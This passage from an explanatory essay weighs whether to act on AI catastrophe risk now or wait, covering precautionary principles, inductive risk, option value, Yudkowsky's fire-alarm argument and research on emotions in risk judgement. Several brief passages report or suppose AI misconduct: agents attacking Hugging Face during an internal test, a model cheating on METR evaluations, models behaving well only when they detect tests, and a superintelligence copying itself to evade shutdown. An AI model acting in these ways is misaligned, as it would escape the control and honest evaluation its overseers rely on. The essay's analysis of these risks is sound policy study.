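The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. It requires people to care "relatively little" about the potential gains, but advanced AI might cure diseases and make poor countries much richer, and a person dying of a disease that AI could cure would care a great deal. One possible reply, based on Jonathan Aldred's interpretation of the condition, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. But people often accept small risks of death for ordinary pleasures, so they do not treat even their own deaths that way. A better reply is that some precautions give up very little. Outside testing of a model might delay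 its benefits by a few weeks, and few people would care much about that compared with extinction. This reply does not extend to a halt lasting decades, which would give up much more.

Gardiner's rule also assumes that caution guarantees an acceptable result. Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in which it does not. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or the lake will die whatever anyone does. Adding the chemical could lead to a dead lake and harmed animals, a total of −17. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

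A rival rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best result available in the same circumstances is smallest. That shortfall is 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so under this rule one should add it.

If a halt to AI might fail, its worst outcome is that people give up AI's benefits and go extinct anyway. Maximin, supposedly the cautious rule, then recommends against the halt. No known AI policy guarantees that a catastrophe will not happen, so very few real decisions about AI strictly meet Gardiner's conditions. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that climate policy has a similar problem, because there is no single decision-maker and nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like. AI also has no single decision-maker,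 so a company that stops has no guarantee that its competitors will.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In its strong form, the principle requires regulation of an activity even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But both regulation and inaction create risks. Sunstein concludes that the principle is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid building advanced systems because they might escape control, and forbid stopping because people might die of diseases the systems would have cured.

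Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that restricting the principle to well-supported threats does not solve the problem. If the harms of a regulation are equally well supported, the principle still recommends both adopting and rejecting it. He also thinks Gardiner's version escapes the objection only by becoming nearly trivial. On Steel's reading, it recommends precaution when precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks. Many rules would give the same advice in such easy cases, so Gardiner's version offers little help with harder ones.

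Steel's version of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how much evidence people need, what harm they want to avoid, and what precaution they should take. Steel also requires precautions to be *proportional*, meaning *consistent* and *efficient*. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

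The rule "If an activity could possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it" fails the consistency test. A ban on advanced AI could possibly cause irreversible harm too, because people could die waiting for a cure that AI might have helped find, so the rule would also forbid the ban. A rule that passes is "If there is scientific evidence that a kind of AI system could escape human control, let independent experts test it before anyone uses it widely." There is some evidence that AI agents could escape human control, and little or none that independent testing would itself cause a loss of control. If two testing schemes offered the same protection, a government should choose the cheaper one.

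Steel's reply answers the charge that precaution is always incoherent, but it doesn't settle the dispute over a halt, which still depends on how people specify the rule. If the harm to avoid is human extinction and mere possibility is enough evidence, a halt fails again, because it could lead to extinction by some other route. If the rule requires scientific evidence, a halt passes only if the evidence that AI could cause extinction meets the standard and the evidence that a halt could do so does not. Specifying the rule identifies the evidence in dispute, but people who disagree about that evidence will still disagree about the halt.

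### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be, as Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). A scientist who declares that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should be much surer than one who declares that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Since evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, Rudner argued, scientists who accept one must judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this *inductive risk*.

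For a decision about precautions, one can write the point as a formula. Let M be the harm from ignoring a real danger and F the harm from guarding against one that does not exist. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when the probability of danger, p, is greater than

F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real danger is as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is justified only when the probability of danger is more than one half. If ignoring a real danger is 99 times as bad, the probability only has to be more than 1%. Someone with a credence of 5% should then take the precaution, even though they think it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

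High stakes lower the evidence needed for acting, but they do not make the danger more probable, so someone who puts its probability at 5% should keep it there. Some writers want precaution to affect beliefs as well, and Hans Jonas proposed giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. Letting the stakes affect both the credence and the threshold for acting would count them twice. Someone who raised their credence from 5% to 20% because extinction would be terrible, and then lowered their threshold for the same reason, would take precautions that neither their evidence nor their values supported. They would also misjudge how AI compares with other dangers.

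Toxicologists have a better way to be cautious. They often take a dose that seems acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. They are adding a margin of safety to the decision, not claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals, and they can change the margin when they learn more.

Some of Rudner's critics said that scientists can avoid these value judgements by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This seems to overlook that a scientist can report a range and say how unreliable it is. But somebody still has to decide when a model is safe enough to train or release, and that requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be.

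Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that. AI developers face the same question, and few of them could honestly claim to meet the 0.001% limit that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested.

### Bengio's argument and the burden of proof

Bengio calls the 5% estimate an important signal but not enough on its own to decide policy, and he does not rely mainly on it. Writing in 2024, he argued that companies were racing to build systems smarter than people, with goals of their own, while nobody knew how to make them behave as intended. "Can we collectively take that chance while we are not sure?" he asked. Because the loss could include everyone, he thought people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there was nothing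 to worry about. He saw many of the reassuring arguments he had heard as intuitions from people who felt certain but could not explain why.

| Rule | What it implies for Bengio's argument | Who has to show what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Take a precaution if it lowers the risk enough to outweigh the benefits lost | Neither side starts with the burden, and both must offer their best estimates |
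| Gardiner's maximin | Take a precaution if it secures an acceptable result and gives up little | Supporters of the precaution must show that the threat is realistic and that the conditions hold |
| Strong precaution | Restrict AI, but also avoid the risks of restricting it | Developers must show that AI is safe, and regulators must show the same about their restrictions |
| Steel's precaution | Take the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test | Supporters must give some evidence of danger, after which remaining uncertainty is no excuse for inaction |
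| Inductive risk | Accept weaker evidence of danger when ignoring it would be much worse than a false alarm | The side whose mistake would do more harm needs stronger evidence |

Bengio claims that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. The first row is less favourable to him, because lack of assurance does not show how much a precaution would help. He grants that slowing down could delay medical advances, and imagines breakthroughs that double life expectancy. In the long run, doubling it would roughly halve the number of deaths each year, from about 60 million to 30 million, a reduction equal to a little under 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Assuming more modest breakthroughs or counting future generations would lower that threshold. But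 the delay might not reduce the risk at all if nobody improved the safety of AI during that year.

His argument is therefore much stronger against complacency than for a long halt. It supports the measures he mostly recommends well, such as research on controlling AI, better regulation and work towards treaties, because they would sacrifice few of the benefits. He also recognises that precaution is harder for competing countries than for a single decision-maker. If humanity could coordinate perfectly, he writes, it could simply avoid experiments with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI.

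Bengio effectively puts the burden of proof on people who say there is nothing to worry about. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh discusses an even more demanding starting point from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then look for ways humanity might be saved. This helps people find safeguards they might otherwise overlook, but it would be a poor way to estimate the risk if the assumption led them to give the danger more weight than the evidence supports.

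Putting much of the burden of proof on developers also makes practical sense because they have most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand asked an international court to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report illustrate this gap in information. Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they can sell it gives them a reason to look for problems and disclose what they find, whereas they may do better by not looking if others must show that it is dangerous.

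How much proof to require is a separate question. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand their possible harms, including any existential threat. Read literally, this is close to a ban, since nobody fully understands even current systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that demanding absolute proof misunderstands precaution. Proponents of an activity usually have to prove its safety only to a certain standard, and some writers would divide the burden of proof between critics and developers. Critics would need some evidence of serious harm before a government could act, and developers would have to supply information about their systems to get approval.

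*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker interpretation of the principle, which permits governments to restrict AI under uncertainty but does not require them to. That interpretation could help protect a country from claims under international economic law if it regulated before the evidence was conclusive.

Requiring proof only before a product goes on sale would also miss some of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when they were not for sale. If developers have to show that they can control a system, they need to do so before giving it tools and a chance to reach the internet, even for testing.

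## Is it better to act now or to wait for clearer evidence?

Expected value, maximin and the precautionary principle help people decide whether to take a precaution. A government can also delay the decision and take the precaution later if AI turns out to be dangerous. Waiting may save it from paying for protection it did not need, but the protection may work less well by then.

### Option value

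In 1974 economists showed that being able to wait has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry made it separately in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

Suppose a dam worth 100 would permanently flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 40 or 140, and surveyors will know which in a few years. Its average value is 90, so a government that had to choose today should build the dam. If the government waits, it can build the dam if the valley is worth 40 and keep the valley if it is worth 140. It then ends up with 100 or 140, an average of 120. Waiting is therefore better as long as it costs less than 20. That 20 is the *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists only because the flood would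 be permanent. If the government could drain and restore the valley at no cost, it could build now and correct any mistake later.

A company that builds a system it may be unable to control resembles the dam builder, so option value seems to favour holding AI back. But holding it back can also do permanent harm. People could die of diseases that a delayed system would have cured, and an agency set up to license AI might outlive its purpose by decades. To choose, a government has to compare the sizes of these losses.

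### A test for acting now

A simple model shows what to compare. Let p be the probability that the danger is real and L the loss if it is. A precaution costs c and averts a share e of the loss, but waiting takes away a share q of that effectiveness. Assume for now that waiting reveals whether the danger is real, and that the precaution would still be worth taking then. The expected cost of acting now is

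c + p(1 − e)L

A government that waits pays for the precaution only if the danger is real, but gets less from it. Its expected cost is

p[c + (1 − e(1 − q))L]

Acting now is better when the first cost is lower than the second, which simplifies to

p·e·q·L > (1 − p)·c

The left side is the expected extra harm from delay, and the right side is the expected waste from guarding against a danger that does not exist.

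If p = 0.05, e = 0.2, L = 1000 and c = 1, the left side is 10q and the right side is 0.95, so acting now is better when waiting would lose more than 9.5% of the precaution's effectiveness. If c is 20 instead, the right side is 19 and the left side cannot exceed 10, so no value of q justifies acting now.

The expensive precaution may still be worth keeping in reserve. Suppose waiting halves its effectiveness. If the danger proves real, the government can spend 20 to avert a loss of 100, a net gain of 80. A 5% chance of that gain is worth 4, while taking the precaution today has an expected value of 10 − 20, or −10. Someone can therefore consistently oppose a drastic measure now and support it if the danger is confirmed.

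Being able to wait also raises the credence people need before acting. If the precaution costs 1 and is available only today, it is worth taking at any credence above 0.5%. If waiting would make the precaution only a tenth less effective, the credence has to exceed about 4.8% to justify acting now.

### When the truth does not come out

The model's most doubtful assumption is that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose there is only a probability r that it does, and that otherwise everyone stays exactly as unsure as before. If a precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking at today's odds, a government that learned nothing would usually take it anyway, late and with less effect. The test then becomes

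p·e·q·L > r·(1 − p)·c

The table shows how much effectiveness waiting must lose before acting now is better, with p, e and L as before.

| Cost of the precaution | Waiting is certain to reveal the truth | Waiting has a one in five chance of revealing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | No loss is enough | No loss is enough |

The case for cheap precautions is much stronger when the government is unlikely to learn more by waiting. This doesn't strengthen the case for the precaution that costs 20. Its expected benefit on present evidence is only 10, so the government should never take it if it will never learn the truth.

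The case for acting early is weaker when a restriction is hard to undo. The cost on the right side of the test is the total cost of a needless precaution, including any cost after people learn it was needless. If a law would cost 1 during the wait but 5 by the time legislators repealed it, q would have to exceed 47.5% instead of 9.5%. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report their largest training runs, lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked it. A treaty or a new agency would probably last longer.

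Waiting can also make a precaution more effective, as Toby Ord argued about specialised research. In that case q is negative, and acting now is worse however few resources it takes. But the model also treats learning about the danger as separate from suffering it, even though the two may coincide. If the first conclusive evidence that AI can escape human control is a permanent escape, the precaution will be useless by the time anyone is sure it was needed.

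### The missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that people waiting for an unmistakable sign of AGI will not get one before AGI exists. He based his argument partly on a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires, then piped smoke into the room. 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

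Latané and Darley also tested groups of three ordinary participants. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, even after it had filled the room. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

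The textbook's explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*. Each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, while the others are doing the same. Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment. He points out that people readily leave when they hear a fire alarm, even though most alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of fire. He infers that an alarm works mainly by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone knows that it is time to leave and that the others know it too, so nobody looks foolish for going.

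Yudkowsky expected no development in AI to have this effect, because people could always dispute what it meant. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts mostly express the feeling of not knowing how to do something, which is the same whether success is fifty years away or two. His examples show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming, but not how often this happens, because he chose cases in which the experts were badly wrong.

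Forecasters can reason well and still expect advanced AI to be far off just before it arrives. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always another 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts at the time had any real model behind their long timelines. He asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, and both sounded much less sure than when they had called AGI decades away. He also cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over all occupations within 121 years, but all tasks within 44. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because, as other readers pointed out,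 the people asked about occupations had first given dates for several specific ones and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

His main prediction has held up fairly well. He wrote that some leading scientists would not accept that AGI was near until AI seemed clever in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. Chatbots now converse fluently, and experts still disagree about whether AGI is near, far off or already here. The attack on Hugging Face did not settle the disagreement either, because people disagree about whether it was a warning about AI or just a security failure. *Warning Shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the public may not notice large advances now that they arrive with each new model.

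### Can concern grow without an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejected his account of alarms. She pointed out that people often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

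Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Concern about the ozone layer seems to have grown this way, with small groups investigating before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them raised worries, although other scientists opposed them until the end. In both cases, people were able to act before there was a sign of danger that everyone accepted.

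She also questioned whether the experiment shows a bias toward too little caution. There was no fire, so the groups that stayed in the room were right. Participants who had not reported the smoke said they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or a "truth gas", and nearly all of them said they had not paid much attention to the others. They may not have known their own motives, but embarrassment cannot fully explain why they stayed.

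In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could. The participants had little reason to fear looking foolish, because the others could not see them. They probably assumed someone else would deal with it. A government may make the same assumption about AI if the leading companies are based abroad.

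The CNM textbook also describes a 2011 review of more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants, which found that the presence of others had less effect on whether people helped when the need for help was clear. This supports Grace's argument, because it suggests that better evidence can move people to act even if nothing as decisive as an alarm ever comes. Developments since 2017 also support it. Hundreds of researchers have publicly called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, and governments have set up institutes to test for dangerous abilities, without any event that settled the argument.

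Grace's account is weakest on speed. The first scientific warning about the ozone layer came in 1974, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted the chemicals responsible, followed 13 years later. AI can change a great deal in one year, so people could grow concerned about it in the normal way and still act too late. Grace suspected that people would agree to act on AI too late, but she did not think this followed from the lack of an alarm.

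In terms of the timing test, Yudkowsky is claiming that r is close to zero. If he is right, people should stop delaying any precaution that is worth its cost at today's odds and loses effectiveness with time. But the lack of an alarm does not make the danger more probable, and it does not justify a precaution that costs 20 and has an expected benefit of 10. Grace likewise advises people whose best guess was to do nothing not to act merely because no alarm is coming. She advises them to ask whether fear of embarrassment has distorted that guess.

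Yudkowsky offers a good test for someone who feels too unsure to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years. They can imagine that everyone else accepted the 50% estimate and thought it right to act. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation was about other people rather than the evidence.

He also warns that delay can become a habit. At the institute he co-founded, people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate next year when the time came. He advises anyone who intends to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months making the best plan they can, and to publish it. Grace proposes building the missing alarm. Buildings have alarms because somebody installed them and decided in advance what people should do when they ring. For AI, she suggests choosing measurable benchmarks before anyone has a reason to argue about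 them, and getting respected institutions to agree on the precautions each result would require.

### Will there be later chances to stop?

Waiting is safer if people will have many more chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints" argument and reconstruct it from remarks by several sceptics. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would want to preserve humanity until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if a machine tried to wipe them out, and then turn it off.

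On this view, a catastrophe would require several steps, and people could stop at each one. They would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let the superintelligence have weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down.

Having many checkpoints is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are five, and people have an even chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five only about 3% of the time. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that competition between countries will be so fierce that every checkpoint fails. The danger then gets through about 22% of the time. Adding more checkpoints would never bring this below 20%, because the same competition would make the new ones fail too.

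Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning, persuasion and almost everything else. It could earn money by trading, hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for permission, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. These worries are plausible, but the definition does not guarantee that every plan would work, since some obstacles may have no way around them, however intelligent the system is. A newly built superintelligence might also need time to gather resources, during which people might notice what it was doing.

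They think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then all refrain. The danger may be hard to recognise, because new models sometimes have abilities nobody predicted and developers still understand little about how their models work. Nor did any leading company join when an open letter in 2023 asked them to pause for six months. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to expect responsible behaviour when the stakes are highest. OpenAI's decision to withhold its latest model for safety in 2026 counts somewhat against this, but that was one company holding back one product, and the checkpoint requires every company to stop.

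The July incidents tested Schmidt's checkpoint on much weaker systems. People noticed what the agents were doing and stopped them, but at the AI Security Institute it took days before anyone knew to use the off switch, and a system better at hiding would have had longer to act.

Some of the checkpoints are also hard to recognise. No single day will mark the change from a partly automated economy to a fully automated one, so people could pass that point without ever deciding to. A chance to intervene is worth much more if someone has set a date or test result that requires a named body to decide whether to continue.

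### The costs of haste

Acting too early has gone badly before. In 1976 American officials, alarmed by a few cases of swine flu at an army base, set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials halted the programme after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. By then more than 40 million people had received it. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the officials for deciding more than they had to at the time. The officials could have made the vaccine immediately and waited for signs of spread before giving it to anyone.

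A government worried about AI can divide its decision in the same way. It could pass the laws and develop the inspection methods needed for a halt without ordering one. Preparing costs much less than halting, and it makes waiting less risky because the government could act quickly if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

The benefits lost to delay are part of c. If AI doubles life expectancy, as Bengio generously assumes, a year's delay would lose about 30 million lives. On a scale where L = 1000 stands for the death of everyone alive, that loss adds about 3.75 to c. A one-year halt that averted a fifth of a 5% risk would then be better now than later only if waiting would make it more than about 36% less effective. If the halt averted only a fiftieth of the risk, its expected benefit would be 1, which is less than the 3.75 lost to delay, so it would not be worthwhile even if the chance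 to act were about to disappear.

The same arithmetic makes small delays much easier to justify. Delaying all the benefits by three weeks for outside testing would mean a loss of about 0.2. Even if testing averted only a fiftieth of the risk, its expected benefit would be about five times that loss.

Early rules can also be wrong in ways that make people less safe. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a law that required the tests used in 2023 might now certify models because they behave well when tested. Companies that had already paid to comply would have a reason to defend that law. Detailed rules need a date by which legislators must renew or replace them, especially while the methods behind them are changing this fast.

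### Better evidence, faster responses or stronger defences

Much of the useful work on policy tries to weaken the *evidence dilemma* described by Bengio and colleagues, which can make it sound as if a government can only act too early or too late. The first edition of their report, in January 2025, described early warning systems and company frameworks that tie particular safeguards to particular findings, much like Grace's alarms. Choosing the response in advance saves time once the evidence arrives.

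Such a trigger depends on reliable measurement. If a government had agreed in 2025 to restrict any model whose time horizon passed 50 hours, it would not have known whether to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's results fell on both sides of that limit depending on how it counted the model's cheating. Such an agreement should therefore specify what happens when the measurement fails, for instance that the developer may not release the model until someone finds a better measurement.

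Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the supply of evidence depends partly on what companies and governments do. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research before regulation. AI companies control access to their systems, and diffuse or unprecedented harms are harder to document than familiar ones, so a high standard of proof will favour harms that are easy to measure. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registration of frontier models, incident reporting, access for independent assessors and protection for whistleblowers.

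The strongest answer to people who want to wait for clearer evidence is that waiting may not produce it. Their case depends on learning something in the meantime, and there may be little chance of that while companies can redact the most informative findings. Someone who opposes restrictions for lack of evidence should therefore be especially keen on rules that would supply it. Such rules would not reveal everything, but they are much less burdensome than a halt.

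In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make some of the same recommendations, though they are far less alarmed. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. They accept that others disagree strongly, and look for policies that would help no matter who is right. They favour *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Stronger cyber defences, for example, are useful whether an attack comes from a criminal, a hostile government or a runaway AI agent.

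They oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could do more damage and fewer outsiders would be equipped to respond. This is a serious objection to a policy that people often propose as cautious, but its strength depends on the type of danger. Wide access helps defenders find and fix software vulnerabilities, but it also lets more people misuse a model, and nobody can recall a model that is already on thousands of computers.

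The great advantage of resilience is that a government can start building it without knowing p. Secure hospitals and power stations would be worth having even if AI never threatened anyone, so little of the money would be wasted. But the slow spread of AI through the economy offers less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, which did not require businesses to adopt them first. And no society can recover from a permanent loss of control. Resilience can help against that danger only by stopping smaller failures from growing into it.

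## How do emotions change judgements of risk?

Deciding whether to act on AI now or wait requires judging how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic and colleagues) distinguishes two ways of making such judgements. "Risk as analysis" uses logic and evidence, while "risk as feelings" is a fast, intuitive reaction to danger. Most experiments on risk as feelings have used hazards such as nuclear power, cancer and electric shocks, so their results may not fully apply to AI.

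### The affect heuristic

People who think a technology is useful usually also think it is safe. Yet among technologies in use, risk and benefit should, if anything, tend to rise together, because people may tolerate danger in a very useful technology but rarely in a useless one. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both risk and benefit by consulting a single feeling about whether the technology is good or bad, a shortcut they called the *affect heuristic*.

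In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, alcohol and chemical plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. If feelings are quicker to consult than arguments, hurried people should rely more on feelings, and their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where −1 would mean that the ratings were perfectly opposed.

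This evidence is weaker than it looks. When Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The unhurried students took only about a second longer per item. Hurried students might also have given one overall verdict on both scales without consulting their feelings.

The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students whose text covered only the good safety record of nuclear power raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02 on a ten-point scale. But the texts changed the intended rating only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45%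 of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

| What people read | What they re-rated | Predicted change | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
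| The risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Learning that a technology was not very useful did not make people think it was more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may recognise that useless technologies are seldom very risky, or may react less emotionally to news about benefits than to news about risks.

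They also stress that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings cause the effect. Some readers may have reasoned that the risk was lower. The text on the benefits of nuclear power said that it reduces dependence on oil from distant countries, which a reader could sensibly count as a reduction in risk. So we can be fairly confident that praise for a technology makes people think it safer, but less confident about why.

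This habit would be especially misleading for AI, because the same ability often makes a system both more useful and more dangerous. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Someone who worries less about AI because a chatbot was brilliant at fixing their code has taken evidence of capability as evidence of safety. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely because they hate AI-generated art is making a similar mistake in the other direction.

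There is still little research on how feelings about AI affect judgements of its risk. In *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 statements about what AI might do in future. People's ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for nearly all the variation in how good or bad they thought each development would be. Their ratings of its likelihood made no significant difference. This is reasonable, since a war would be just as bad if it were unlikely. The survey did not manipulate anyone's feelings, so it can't show whether people disliked some uses of AI because they seemed risky or thought them risky because they disliked them.

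### When feeling and judgement come apart

The affect heuristic is a theory about how people form judgements, but *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) claimed that feelings can also drive behaviour independently of judgements. Most theories of choice assumed that people estimate how likely and how desirable each outcome is, combine the two and act on the result. The paper argued that emotions felt while deciding can override that result. For example, someone who is afraid of flying may believe that it is safer than driving and still drive.

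Feelings can depart from estimates because they respond to other things, such as how vividly someone can picture an outcome. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) gives an example from insurance. People were willing to pay more for flight insurance against losses from terrorism than for flight insurance against losses from any cause, even though the second policy also covers terrorism. The word "terrorism" brings a picture to mind in a way that "any cause" does not. Similarly, people might pay more to prevent an AI-designed plague than to prevent every kind of AI catastrophe.

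### Neglecting probability

If people respond mainly to the picture of a disaster, its probability may hardly affect them. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to say how much they would pay to avoid the shock. As Sunstein and Zeckhauser report, the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

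Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this *probability neglect* and emphasise that it makes people overreact to unlikely dangers. But we can't tell from the prices alone which reaction was wrong. If avoiding a 1% chance of a shock is worth $7, avoiding a 99% chance should be worth nearly $700. If $10 is the right price for avoiding the 99% chance, avoiding the 1% chance is worth about ten cents. Similarly, someone who dreads a 0.1% risk from AI as much as a 25% risk will probably do too much if the risk is 0.1% or too little if it is 25%.

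Emotion may not explain the whole difference between shocks and money. Anyone can work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents, but there is no obvious way to calculate 1% of a pain. Even the people facing the $20 penalty paid only 18 times as much to avoid a chance 99 times as large.

Evidence for the wider theory has also been hard to replicate. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 70% when they had a 1% chance of getting what they chose, compared with 35% when they were sure to get it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain.

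Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, and related evidence is mixed. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that the payment people wanted for facing a shock did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance. Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave people real shocks and found that they weighted probabilities much as people had in earlier studies. But *Money does not stink* used real smells and real losses of money, and found people less sensitive to probability when gambling with unpleasant smells than with money. The researchers had matched the money to what each person would pay to avoid the smell, so the difference was not simply because the smells were worse than the losses. Strong feelings may well make people neglect probability in some circumstances, but the original contrast of $7 and $10 is a poor guide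 to the size of the effect.

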